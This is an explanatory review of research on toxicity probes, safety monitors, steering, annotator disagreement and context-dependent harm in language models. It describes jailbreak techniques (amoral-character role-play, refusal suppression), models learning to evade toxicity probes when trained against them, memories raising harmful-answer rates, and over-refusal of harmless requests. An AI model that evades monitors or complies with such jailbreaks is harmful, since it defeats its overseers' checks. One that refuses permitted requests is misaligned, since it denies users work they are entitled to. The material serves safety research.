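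The GOAL method trains the model on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that resemble them. It takes the weight changes for the harmless prompts and projects out the directions that dominate the changes for the harmful ones. It also trains the model to keep the two groups' final vectors apart. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in per cent. OR-Bench-Hard and OKTest both contain harmless prompts that look unsafe, but only OR-Bench-Hard supplied training examples.

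| Training | Answered: OR-Bench-Hard | Answered: OKTest | Safe responses: JailbreakBench | Safe responses: four other harm tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 76.0 | 96 | 99.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 92.3 | 96 | 97.9 |
| Harmful examples at half weight | 68.6 | 96.7 | 86 | 87.8 |
| GOAL | 77.0 | 97.0 | 96 | 98.6 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on 500 examples, 100 of which looked harmful but were harmless. GOAL added another 11 points on OR-Bench-Hard. Giving harmful examples less weight also reduced over-refusal, but it made the model considerably less safe. To check the quality of the responses, human raters judged 200 from each model. They rated 76.0% of GOAL's responses both helpful and correct, compared with 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

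### Dependence on particular words

Toxicity probes have a similar problem with wording. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced the score of a toxicity probe in Gemma-2-2B back through the model. They replaced the feed-forward networks with components trained to give nearly the same output from a few active features, which let them calculate how much each feature contributed to the score.

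A few features explained a substantial part of the score, and two in the first layer accounted for most of that part. One responded to insults about people's intelligence or rationality and was active in roughly half the prompts. The other responded to slurs and strong swearwords. A first-layer feature can reflect little of the surrounding sentence, so this part of the probe works rather like a word list.

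The training data may have encouraged this. Palit and colleagues paired texts by context to separate toxic intent from keywords. But if the two texts in a pair have much the same meaning, the main difference a probe can learn is their wording. Other probes in the study also used shortcuts. The most informative feature for truthfulness responded to place names, because many false statements in the dataset put a city in the wrong country.

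These findings make quoted slurs a difficult case. Palit and colleagues describe a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and then continues neutrally. A high toxicity score is reasonable because the quoted words are toxic, but it doesn't justify blocking the report. An operator would also need to measure how the writer uses the words.

The same study compared the features that contribute to the probe's score with those that contribute to the model's next word. Removing features that contributed only to the score lowered its average from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing features that contributed only to the next word changed it every time and left the average score at 101.8. Palit and colleagues conclude that recognising a concept and generating text rely on separate mechanisms, as Shaik and colleagues had argued for toxicity. But the separation is partly a result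 of how they selected the features, since they excluded from each set any feature that contributed to both the score and the next word. Removing these shared features lowered the score by 66 and changed the next word in 38% of prompts, so the two mechanisms overlap considerably.

If a toxicity direction depends on offensive words, it should be harder to find in data that contains few of them. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) looked for one using ToxiGen, whose statements about minority groups contain almost no profanity. The first candidate was the difference between the means of toxic and benign statements. Removing it stopped the model from refusing outright, but the model still did not write toxic text, so the direction may have been more closely related to refusal than to toxicity. The second candidate was the difference between the vectors of a model that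 writes toxic text and one that does not. Removing that direction made the output unintelligible.

Yu and colleagues concluded that they had no valid linear direction for toxicity. They report the attempt only briefly and without scores, and they required a direction to control what the model writes, which is harder than classifying text. Li and colleagues used linear probes on individual attention heads in a different model to classify ToxiGen statements and steer the model. A difference of means can therefore miss a toxicity direction, so Yu and colleagues' failure does not show that none exists.

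### Coverage, selectivity and new data

How useful a boundary is in practice depends on its coverage, the share of harmful texts it catches, and its selectivity, how well it avoids flagging harmless ones. Moving the boundary to catch more harmful texts usually flags more harmless ones too. AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so it does not show how a system will perform at the threshold an operator chooses.

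In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested this on responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They compared probes on the model's internal vectors with two monitors that read the text: Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they fine-tuned for the task. The rolling probe combines its readings over neighbouring tokens. In the table, AUC is for complete responses, and the other columns are for monitoring while the model writes.

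| Monitor | AUC | Harmful responses caught | Typical point of first alarm | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 26% of the way through | 14.5% |
| Probe on average of tokens | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% | 8.1% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |

The last-token and rolling probes had almost the same AUC, but the rolling probe was much better at monitoring text as it was being written. The fine-tuned Qwen model did extremely well on complete responses but poorly on unfinished ones. A boundary that works on finished text may therefore fail while text is still being written. This is a concern for SASA because its boundary comes from finished comments.

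False alarms matter most when harmful text is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful. At the rates in the table, the rolling probe would catch 91 of them and flag 168 safe responses, so 35% of its alarms would be correct. Qwen3Guard would catch 95 but flag 574 safe responses, so only 14% of its alarms would be correct. The rolling probe's fewer false alarms could justify missing four more harmful responses.

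The thresholds may not carry over to new data. Guan and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to flag 5% of safe responses in one set of complete responses. On the test set, the probe on averaged tokens flagged 19.0% of safe responses and the rolling probe 12.2%, while Qwen3Guard flagged 5.6%. The probes still ranked the new responses well, so the main problem was the position of the boundary. An operator could correct the threshold using a sample of recent safe responses.

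A change of topic or source can also make the ranking less accurate. The harm probes of Shah and colleagues did much worse on prompts from other sources. The same risk applies after deployment, when users' conversations may differ from any test set. Guan and colleagues cite 2026 research by Kramár and others, which found that such shifts caused probes to fail in production.

Probes add much less computation than text monitors when they can reuse vectors that the model computes anyway. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation as the rolling probe. A system could combine the two by running the probe on every response and a text monitor only on those the probe flags. In the example, the text monitor would check 259 of the 10,000 responses, but it could not catch the nine harmful ones that the probe missed.

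### Steering, preference training and blocking

Guan and colleagues also compared ways of preventing harmful answers in three models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model with DPO and steered others by adding a difference between contrasting examples, using probe directions, or applying a newer flow-based method. They then tried two attacks, telling the model either to play an amoral character (AIM) or to avoid the usual phrases for refusing (refusal suppression). They repeated the tests after fine-tuning the models on harmless instructions, which can weaken safety training. The table gives average percentages, with results after fine-tuning in brackets.

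| Method | AIM attacks that succeed | Refusal-suppression attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 (73.5) | 28.8 (39.4) | 20.5 (16.9) |
| DPO | 2.7 (43.6) | 1.7 (14.9) | 27.7 (17.5) |
| Contrastive steering | 40.7 (73.9) | 29.1 (39.8) | 21.7 (16.4) |
| Probe-based steering | 40.9 (73.5) | 28.9 (39.1) | 20.3 (16.4) |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8 (60.2) | 19.8 (35.8) | 28.1 (30.8) |

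DPO gave by far the best protection, but much of it disappeared after the harmless fine-tuning. Contrastive and probe-based steering made almost no difference. Flow-based steering helped somewhat and could match or beat DPO with only a few high-quality training examples. DPO continued to improve with more data. The comparison did not include methods with several learned boundaries, such as BarrierSteer, so it does not show that steering in general is ineffective against attacks.

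Using a probe to block answers worked much better than using one to steer the model. In the 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning after DPO had raised the average success rate of the two attacks from 5.8% to 50.0%. When a refusal replaced every response that the rolling probe flagged, the attack success rate fell to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. Asking the model to rewrite flagged responses also brought the attack success rate down to 4.2%, and the model refused 12.0% of harmless requests.

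In this experiment, however, the probe was attached to a separate 32-billion-parameter model, which had to process every response again. A probe on the model that writes the answer would avoid this extra computation. The attacks were also fixed in advance. Guan and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the probe and looks for prompts that keep its score low.

### Training a model against its own probe

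A probe can also serve as a training signal by rewarding a model for responses that receive a low toxicity score. The model may then learn to avoid detection while staying just as toxic. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested this on a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training. The model wrote five replies to each toxic comment. They used a probe on the model's internal vectors to pick the least and most toxic replies, then trained the model with DPO to prefer the least toxic one. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a text classifier and with the average of ten probes. Afterwards they measured how well three kinds of probe could still detect toxic replies: those used in training, others they had held back,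 and new ones fitted to the trained model.

| Replies chosen by | Toxic replies after training | AUC: probes used in training | AUC: held-back probes | AUC: new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. All three methods reduced toxicity. The probes still worked after the model had trained on their choices, but they worked less well after training with the text classifier.

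Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training favours preserving the features that distinguish good replies from bad ones. A simpler explanation is that the probe only chose between replies the original model had already written. DPO then changed the probabilities of those replies, and it did not reward changes to the internal vectors that would make the probe misclassify them.

A second experiment did reward such changes. Wehner and Fritz trained the model to predict toxic comments while adding a penalty for the probe's score:

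total loss = prediction loss + λ p(h)

Here p(h) is the probability of toxicity that the probe assigns to the internal vector h, and λ, set to 1, is the strength of the penalty. The model could lower this loss by moving h across the probe's boundary. Training on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. The probes used in training had an AUC of 0.974 without the penalty and between 0.942 and 0.958 with it, which suggests that the model evaded them slightly. New probes scored between 0.957 and 0.973, so toxicity remained easy to detect after refitting the boundary.

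This is encouraging but weak evidence. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies. The same text classifier labelled the examples for the probes and scored the final replies, so a toxic reply that the classifier missed would have counted as a success. Wehner and Fritz cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade ordinary linear probes during reinforcement learning, while probes that used attention or took the maximum over tokens were harder to evade.

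SASA also favours tokens whose margins are high only because of an error in the boundary, although it does so without any training. A high margin is therefore weaker evidence that a text is harmless if SASA helped to write it, so an operator should check the output with a separate classifier.

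## Whose judgement the boundary records

A separate classifier is a useful check only if its own labels are sound. Most of the labels behind these boundaries began as people's judgements of individual texts. When raters disagreed, researchers still had to choose a single label for each text, and the boundary depends on how they chose it.

### From ratings to two classes

The comments that define SASA's boundary come from Civil Comments, a platform that about 50 English-language news sites used. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reports that up to ten annotators rated each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". The comment's score is the share of annotators who chose one of the first two options. If four out of ten did, the score is 0.4, whether they chose "toxic" or "very toxic". "Hard to say" counts the same as "not toxic".

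SASA's formula needs two classes, so someone has to choose a cut-off for the toxicity score. According to *Which one is more toxic?* (2022), the Jigsaw competition counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic in its evaluation. Ko and colleagues counted every score above 0. If ten annotators rate a text, it counts as toxic under the competition's rule when at least five of them object, while a single objection is enough under Ko and colleagues' rule.

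*Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) counts about 7% of the 1.8 million comments in the competition's training set as toxic at the 0.5 cut-off, but Ko and colleagues' rule labelled 30% of their two million comments toxic. If the 7% holds for the whole collection, about three quarters of the comments that define SASA's unfavourable region are ones that most annotators did not call toxic.

The veto rule also becomes stricter as more people rate a comment. If each annotator has a 10% chance of objecting to a sarcastic remark, the chance of at least one objection is 41% with five annotators and 65% with ten. Two equally sarcastic remarks can therefore end up in different classes because more people rated one of them.

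### Why no cut-off suits everyone

Suppose ten annotators rate two posts, and two of them belong to a minority. The first post contains a coded insult that offends only those two, so it scores 0.2. The second is a friendly post in the minority's own idiom. Only the other eight annotators find it offensive, so it scores 0.8.

| Rule | Coded insult (0.2) | Friendly post (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic if above 0 | Toxic | Toxic |
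| Toxic if 0.5 or more | Not toxic | Toxic |
| Toxic if 0.9 or more | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| The minority annotators' view | Toxic | Not toxic |

The 0.5 rule gives the majority's verdict on both posts. No cut-off gives the minority's verdict on both, because it would have to be no higher than 0.2 to catch the insult and above 0.8 to allow the friendly post. The friendly post has the higher toxicity score, so any cut-off that catches the insult also catches the friendly post.

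The example also assumes, optimistically, that the panel includes two members of the minority. If a group makes up 5% of annotators and panels are random, 77% of five-person panels and 60% of ten-person panels have no member of the group. On those panels, the coded insult would score 0, and even the veto rule would treat it as harmless. Researchers can avoid this by recruiting groups separately. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) collected 15 ratings for each of 25,500 comments, five from each of three pools of raters. But averaging all 15 would again hide the differences between the pools.

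### Annotators' beliefs and dialect

Researchers have known for years that toxicity labels depend on who assigns them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the main studies. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

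A later study by Sap and colleagues, from 2022, found that annotators with more racist beliefs tended to see more toxicity in African American English and less in anti-Black language. The example of the two posts shows this pattern, since the same people miss an insult and object to a harmless idiom.

These biases also affect attempts to control what a model writes. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) found that detoxified models became worse at predicting text in African American English and text about minority groups.

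A small example shows how this could happen with SASA. Suppose the first coordinate measures insults and the second measures features of a dialect. Non-toxic comments average (0, 0). Of the comments labelled toxic, 80% are insults at (4, 0) and 20% are harmless dialect posts at (0, 4) that annotators misjudged, so the toxic average is (3.2, 0.8). With a difference-of-means boundary, the margin is 1.65 for a harmless text at (0, 0) and 0.68 for a harmless dialect text at (0, 4).

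Both texts are on the favourable side, so a filter would allow both, but SASA compares candidates with each other. If these are the only two candidates and β is 10, SASA multiplies the odds against the dialect text by about 90. A bias too small to make a filter block any dialect text can therefore still nearly stop a model from writing in the dialect.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a classifier from Unitary, the company behind Detoxify. On average, it scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic than standard American English and gave it 8.8 times the score for "identity hate". These ratios show bias only if the two sets of texts were equally toxic. Ghimire argues that the choice of cut-off does more harm than the biased score, because the cut-off determines whose posts a platform removes.

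Filtering may also leave models with too little of the dialect to learn from. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research that found automated quality and toxicity filters removed a disproportionate amount of African American English from training data. The dialect made up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. The experiments with 4chan posts suggested that concepts that are rare in the training data tend to share their directions with unrelated concepts. If that is also true of dialects, a model trained on little African American English may not separate it well from abuse, and better labels alone would not solve the problem.

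### Reclaimed slurs

Some communities have reclaimed slurs, and members may use these words to express pride or friendship. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur for their own community, with 100 posts each for the n-word, the anti-gay f-word and the b-word. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation model to report each post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the community and then if the author did not.

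Members of the same community often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was at most 0.33 for every question about every word. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the question of whether to report a post by a member of the community. Recruiting annotators from the affected group is therefore not enough to produce a single correct label.

For each post, Chance and colleagues then compared Perspective's score for identity attacks with the share of annotators who would report the post. The table gives the average gap between the two, so a lower number means a closer match.

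| Word | If the author is a member | If the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word are much closer to what Black annotators would want if the author were not Black. It scored none of these posts below 0.40. Perspective also failed to account for other meanings of the f-word, such as the British slang for a cigarette. It scored a post that used the word this way, about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report the post.

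The sample was small, and the annotators came from networks of AI researchers, so the exact figures may not apply to the wider communities. But no boundary, flat or curved, can account for the dependence on the author, because a post has the same embedding whoever wrote it. The system would need information about the author as well as the text.

The outsider's standard may be right for text that a model writes. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model is never a member of the community, and that users may not accept reclaimed slurs from it even if it claims to be one. But the paper also warns against labelling every training document that contains a reclaimed slur as harmful, which would probably make the model worse at the language that surrounds the word.

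Newer moderation systems still seem to have trouble telling reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave the same 300 posts to four general-purpose language models and four built for moderation, then compared each system's classification of the posts as reclaimed or derogatory with the annotators' majority vote. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system. WildGuard, a moderation model designed for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

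These results partly reflect the standard of comparison, which was a majority vote among annotators. When the annotators judged whether a use of the n-word was reclaimed, their agreement was −0.025, no better than chance. A majority vote with so little agreement is close to arbitrary, and even a very good system could not match it reliably. This disagreement explains less of WildGuard's results, because WildGuard made no distinction between the two uses.

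Chance and Chang also tried adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved the most, with its F1 score for reclaimed uses rising from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability it assigned to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from lower probabilities for both kinds of use, which has the same effect as raising a cut-off.

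### How far people disagree about harm

People disagree about whether a request is harmful, as well as about whether the wording of a text is toxic. Schramowski and colleagues' two groups already differed widely about eating meat. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied such disagreements systematically, using requests a person might send to an AI assistant.

A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts from an existing safety test, running from completely harmless to clearly harmful in steps of 0.1, for a total of 62,612 prompts. In the set about locks, for example, the harmless version asks how a pin tumbler lock works, the middle one asks about opening a lock with everyday items, and the harmful one asks how to pick a house lock without leaving a trace. Other models then listed the harmful actions, harmful effects and human values that each prompt involved.

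A search algorithm picked 150 prompts on a wide range of topics, with 64% of them at the three middle levels of harm. One hundred people in the United States each rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers gave them a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a request for help with trafficking children as an example of 100, and told them to rate everything else according to their own values.

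People agreed about the extremes. A few clearly harmful prompts, added as a check, had an average rating of 92, and a few clearly harmless ones had an average of 7. People disagreed most about prompts that the researchers had designed for levels 0.4 to 0.8. One of the most divisive was a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. A researcher or a nurse could need the answer, but so could someone at risk.

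The experiments with language models give an idea of how much people disagreed. Li, Mire and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the average ratings for 100 of the prompts and had it predict ratings for the other 50. Its predictions differed from individual people's ratings by 25.4 points on average. When it saw one person's own ratings instead, the error for that person fell to 19.6 points. Some of this improvement may come from learning whether a person tends to give high or low numbers, rather than from learning about their values.

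WildGuard's yes-or-no verdicts, converted to 100 and 0, had an average error of 40.3 points, slightly worse than the 38.6 for random guessing. Its probabilities did slightly better than guessing, at 36.4. Yes-or-no verdicts do badly on borderline prompts because if someone rates a prompt at 50, both answers are wrong by 50 points. Most of the prompts were borderline by design, so the test exaggerates how often a binary boundary would fail in ordinary use.

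### What predicts a rating

Features of the prompts accounted for 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime had higher ratings than those involving psychological or social harm.

People who used social media more often or had more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings. Raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation had no clear effect on their own, but some of them slightly changed how much weight people gave to particular harms. The largest of these effects was under 0.04 standard deviations.

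Li, Mire and colleagues argue that the traits matter despite the small percentages, because the prompts ranged from harmless to harmful and differences between them were bound to dominate. That is fair, but knowing someone's age, politics and education would still reveal only a small part of how they differ from other raters. The gain from using a person's own ratings suggests that raters differed consistently as individuals.

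In a test directly relevant to boundaries in embedding space, Li, Mire and colleagues averaged the final-layer vectors of each prompt in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and used principal component analysis to reduce them to 119 coordinates. A linear model using 70 of these coordinates accounted for 39% of the variation in ratings, which they treat as a practical upper limit for such a model. The figure would probably be lower for new prompts, since 70 coordinates are a lot for only 150 prompts.

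No method that uses only the prompt can account for all of the remaining variation. If one person rates a prompt at 20 and another rates it at 80, any single prediction will be wrong by at least 30 points for one of them, however accurate the boundary is. The study covers only English prompts and people in the United States, so it does not measure how much judgements differ between countries.

### Language models as annotators

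Researchers increasingly use language models to label text. Belo and colleagues, for example, used a large Llama model to decide whether answers were harmful. This is cheaper than paying people and spares them from reading abuse, but it is unclear whose views the labels reflect.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared labels from three language models with those of individual human annotators. They used four English datasets: two on toxicity, one on offensiveness and one on politeness. They gave the models three differently worded prompts for each dataset and collected about 75,000 labels.

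They found no consistent bias towards any group. The models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. The differences were also small. In comparisons between two groups, the probability that a model would agree with one over the other was between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.50 means no preference.

Disagreement among the human annotators predicted the models' agreement much better than demographics did. Brown and colleagues measured it by entropy:

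entropy = −Σ p(x) log p(x) / log n

Here p(x) is the share of annotators who chose label x, and n is the number of possible labels. With two labels, a 5–5 split has an entropy of 1 and a 9–1 split 0.47. Part of the effect is arithmetic, because either label a model picks on a 5–5 split matches half of the annotators' choices, while the majority label on a 9–1 split matches nine out of ten.

Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers using these models need not worry much about under-representing particular groups. The evidence supports this for average agreement in these datasets, but an average can hide the cases that matter most. If a model agrees with each of two groups on 95% of texts, its disagreements with one group could be a random mixture, while its disagreements with the other could all be over posts in that group's own dialect. The study also combined all non-white annotators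 into one group, so it could not show whether the models agreed less with Black annotators.

### What reward models give to every token

Many developers train their language models with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new responses. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. It recorded the score each model gave to every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 in those built on Gemma 2.

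Much of the ranking was unsurprising. Words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope" scored highest in a small Gemma-based model, and "freedom" ranked first in a Llama-based one. The lowest scores were more troubling. In the Gemma-based model, "blacks" scored −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31. In the Llama-based model, most of the lowest-scoring tokens were code fragments, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score shown, −11.31, below "jihadists" at −11.06.

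These scores alone are weak evidence of prejudice. The name of any group of people is an odd answer to the question, and both "blacks" and "homosexuals" can sound hostile as nouns, so a reward model could give them low scores for their tone. Comparing their scores with those for "whites" and "heterosexuals" would help separate these explanations.

Two further results are harder to explain by tone. Christian and colleagues compared the reward models with a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. Among about 7,500 items, "Black people" was around 200th in the human ranking but around 6,600th on average in the models' rankings. The website's users are not a representative sample, but the gap is very large. In the small Gemma-based model, the lowest-scoring short answers also included strings containing "Jews", both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever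 and when it asked for the worst. The model seems to have learned to penalise the word itself, because if it had learned that Jews were bad, the word should have scored well as an answer to the second question.

Christian and colleagues think the training data is the likely cause. If words for minority groups appear mostly in unsafe or rejected responses, a reward model can learn to penalise the words themselves. The same could happen to a boundary that uses Ko and colleagues' formula for preference data, which averages the differences between preferred and rejected responses. A word that appears mainly in rejected responses shifts the direction away from every text that contains it.

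The reward models' rankings of the items from the website also differed from each other. The average correlation was 0.55 between two models (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings) and only 0.29 between a model and the human ranking. Developers who replace one reward model with another may therefore change whose preferences their system reflects, even if the two models score about equally well on standard tests.

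### Harm in one text and harm across many

Each rating discussed so far applies to a single text. Rauh and colleagues distinguish instance harm, which a single output such as a slur can cause, from distributional harm, which appears only across many outputs. The sentence "he was a doctor" harms nobody, but a model that nearly always makes doctors male reinforces a stereotype.

Suppose one model writes 1,000 stories about doctors, and the doctor is a man in 900 of them. Another model also writes 1,000, with 500 about men and 500 about women. Each story is harmless on its own, so a perfect boundary would put all 2,000 in the favourable region, and the two models would get the same result. More annotators, a different cut-off or a curved boundary would not help, because the harm is in the proportion of men to women, which cannot be judged from a single story.

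Steering can even cause this kind of harm. Suppose a model gives a male character a husband in 5% of its stories, and the boundary is slightly biased against words for gay people. If steering cuts the odds of such a story to a tenth, the share falls to about 0.5%. Each story is fine on its own, but gay couples have almost disappeared from the model's stories.

Some outputs cause both kinds of harm. Rauh and colleagues discuss StereoSet, a test that compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotype and its opposite. A model does well if the two are equal, but some stereotypes are so harmful that a model should not write them at all.

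Detecting distributional harm requires counting or comparing across many outputs, as researchers often do when they study bias. Of the 17 tests that Rauh and colleagues reviewed, only four measured instance harm, including RealToxicityPrompts. A detoxification method can therefore score very well on RealToxicityPrompts while making a model's output more skewed overall.

Counting also requires a standard to compare against. If 60% of a country's doctors are men, some people would want 60% of the doctors in the model's stories to be men, while others would want half. Ratings of single texts cannot be used to choose between these standards, because the annotators never saw the proportions.

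## Separate boundaries for separate communities

A rating of a single text also leaves out who will read it. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks what dose of zolpidem, a sleeping pill, would be dangerous. The answer is useful to most people but could be deadly for a reader with depression who is thinking about suicide. More careful labelling would not solve this problem, because two raters could agree about both readers and still have no single label to give the text.

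### The argument from relative harm

The case against a single boundary has three premises:

1. Whether a text does harm can depend on who receives it.
2. A model that sees only the text computes one embedding for it, whoever the recipient is.
3. A boundary gives one verdict for each embedding.

A classifier whose only input is the text gives a text the same label for every reader. If the text harms one person and not another, that label is wrong for one of them. No single boundary of this kind can therefore be right for everyone, whatever its shape, including curved boundaries and polytopes.

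The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise or argue that the conclusion rarely matters. It doesn't matter for most text. A weather report is harmless to nearly everyone, and a bomb recipe is dangerous whoever reads it, partly because the victims are other people. But people often use language models for personal advice, and the first premise has some support there.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Another language model then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first without a profile and then with one. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe") on average. The same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for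 highly vulnerable clients and 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability.

The size of this gap is uncertain. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the scores against experts' judgements, and a model may give a lower score simply because its input describes somebody as vulnerable.

### Describing the reader in the prompt

The second premise is easier to dispute, because the text need not be embedded alone. A context embedding depends on everything in the prompt. If a user writes "I am being treated for depression" before asking about zolpidem, the same answer has a different position in the space, so a single boundary can classify it differently with and without that statement. This helps only if the user's description moves the embedding far enough and in the right direction.

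In and colleagues tested this by giving 18 models a user's profile with each request. On average, the models refused only 18.6% of the 1,507 requests that were unsafe for the person described. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 63.8%, but also refused about 30% of the requests that were safe for the user. Three versions of Llama Guard caught between 4% and 6% of the unsafe requests. All these models are old, and current ones may do better.

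Some of the labels are also debatable. A model fails the test if it buys margarita ingredients for someone with depression, or tells a person with an arson conviction how to light a fire quickly. Many people would call it patronising to refuse to buy the ingredients.

Kempermann and colleagues tried a more realistic version by adding one, three or five facts about the client to the question. With more facts, the safety score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score without a profile. The choice of facts was not the main problem, since for health questions the five facts that users said they were most likely to mention included, on average, 4.5 of the five that professionals considered most relevant.

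Personal details can also shift a harmful request towards the harmless region of the embedding space. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that remember earlier conversations. The memories were truthful and harmless, such as a user's interest in hiking. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of harmful requests without these memories and to between 24.5% and 29.3% with them, depending on the memory system. In Qwen3-8B's embedding space, harmful requests were close to one another, but adding the memories shifted them towards harmless requests.

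The effect was strongest when the memories matched the topic of the request, so the model seems to have treated them as an innocent explanation. In a harder version of the test, the increase was largest for a bereaved woman who relied on the assistant for emotional support. Reminding the model not to use personal details to justify unsafe requests helped a good deal. With one memory system, the reminder lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate from 28.7% to 19.6%, below the 23.1% it had without memories.

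A model will often have no description of its readers, even if it could use one perfectly. People may not want to tell a company about their mental health, and a forum post or a news summary has many readers. If an article on overdoses helps 990 readers and endangers ten, describing all thousand in the prompt would not make it safe for everyone, and the publisher would still have to weigh the benefit against the danger. The objection is therefore strongest for private conversations with users who are willing to describe themselves.

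### Different thresholds and different directions

Communities can disagree about a boundary in two ways, which need different remedies. In the first, they rank texts in the same order but set different thresholds. For example, if two people score texts by how insulting they are, one might reject everything above 2 and the other everything above 4. They disagree only about the texts between 2 and 4, and giving each person their own threshold would settle it.

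Now suppose the first coordinate measures swearing and the second measures contempt for a religion. One person scores texts along (1, 0), the other along (0, 1), and both reject scores above 2. A text at (3, 0) offends only the first person, and a text at (0, 3) offends only the second. They disagree about the direction, which determines what counts as offensive at all. If they have to share one direction, no threshold can satisfy both. The coded insult and the friendly post in the minority's idiom posed the same problem.

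Comparing the texts that two groups reject can help show whether the groups differ only in strictness or also in the direction of their boundaries. If one group is only stricter, it will reject every text that the other rejects, plus some more. If each group rejects texts that the other accepts, either the directions differ or the ratings are noisy. Average ratings can hide this disagreement. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* uses odds ratios to compare how readily different pools of raters call comments toxic, but two equally strict pools could have a ratio of 1 while objecting to entirely different comments.

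The evidence points to a mixture. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed about 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive", which the paper interprets as disagreement about severity. That reading is plausible, but in the other 57.4% at least one annotator called the post normal. The "offensive" label also lies between the other two, so random mistakes alone could make it the most disputed.

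*ModelCitizens* (2025) compares annotators from the group a text is about with outsiders. It counts "missed harm", where only the group's members see a problem, and "amplified harm", where only outsiders do. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, which could be because they have a lower threshold for calling text toxic. For content about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, missed and amplified harm were more balanced, which a difference in threshold alone would not produce.

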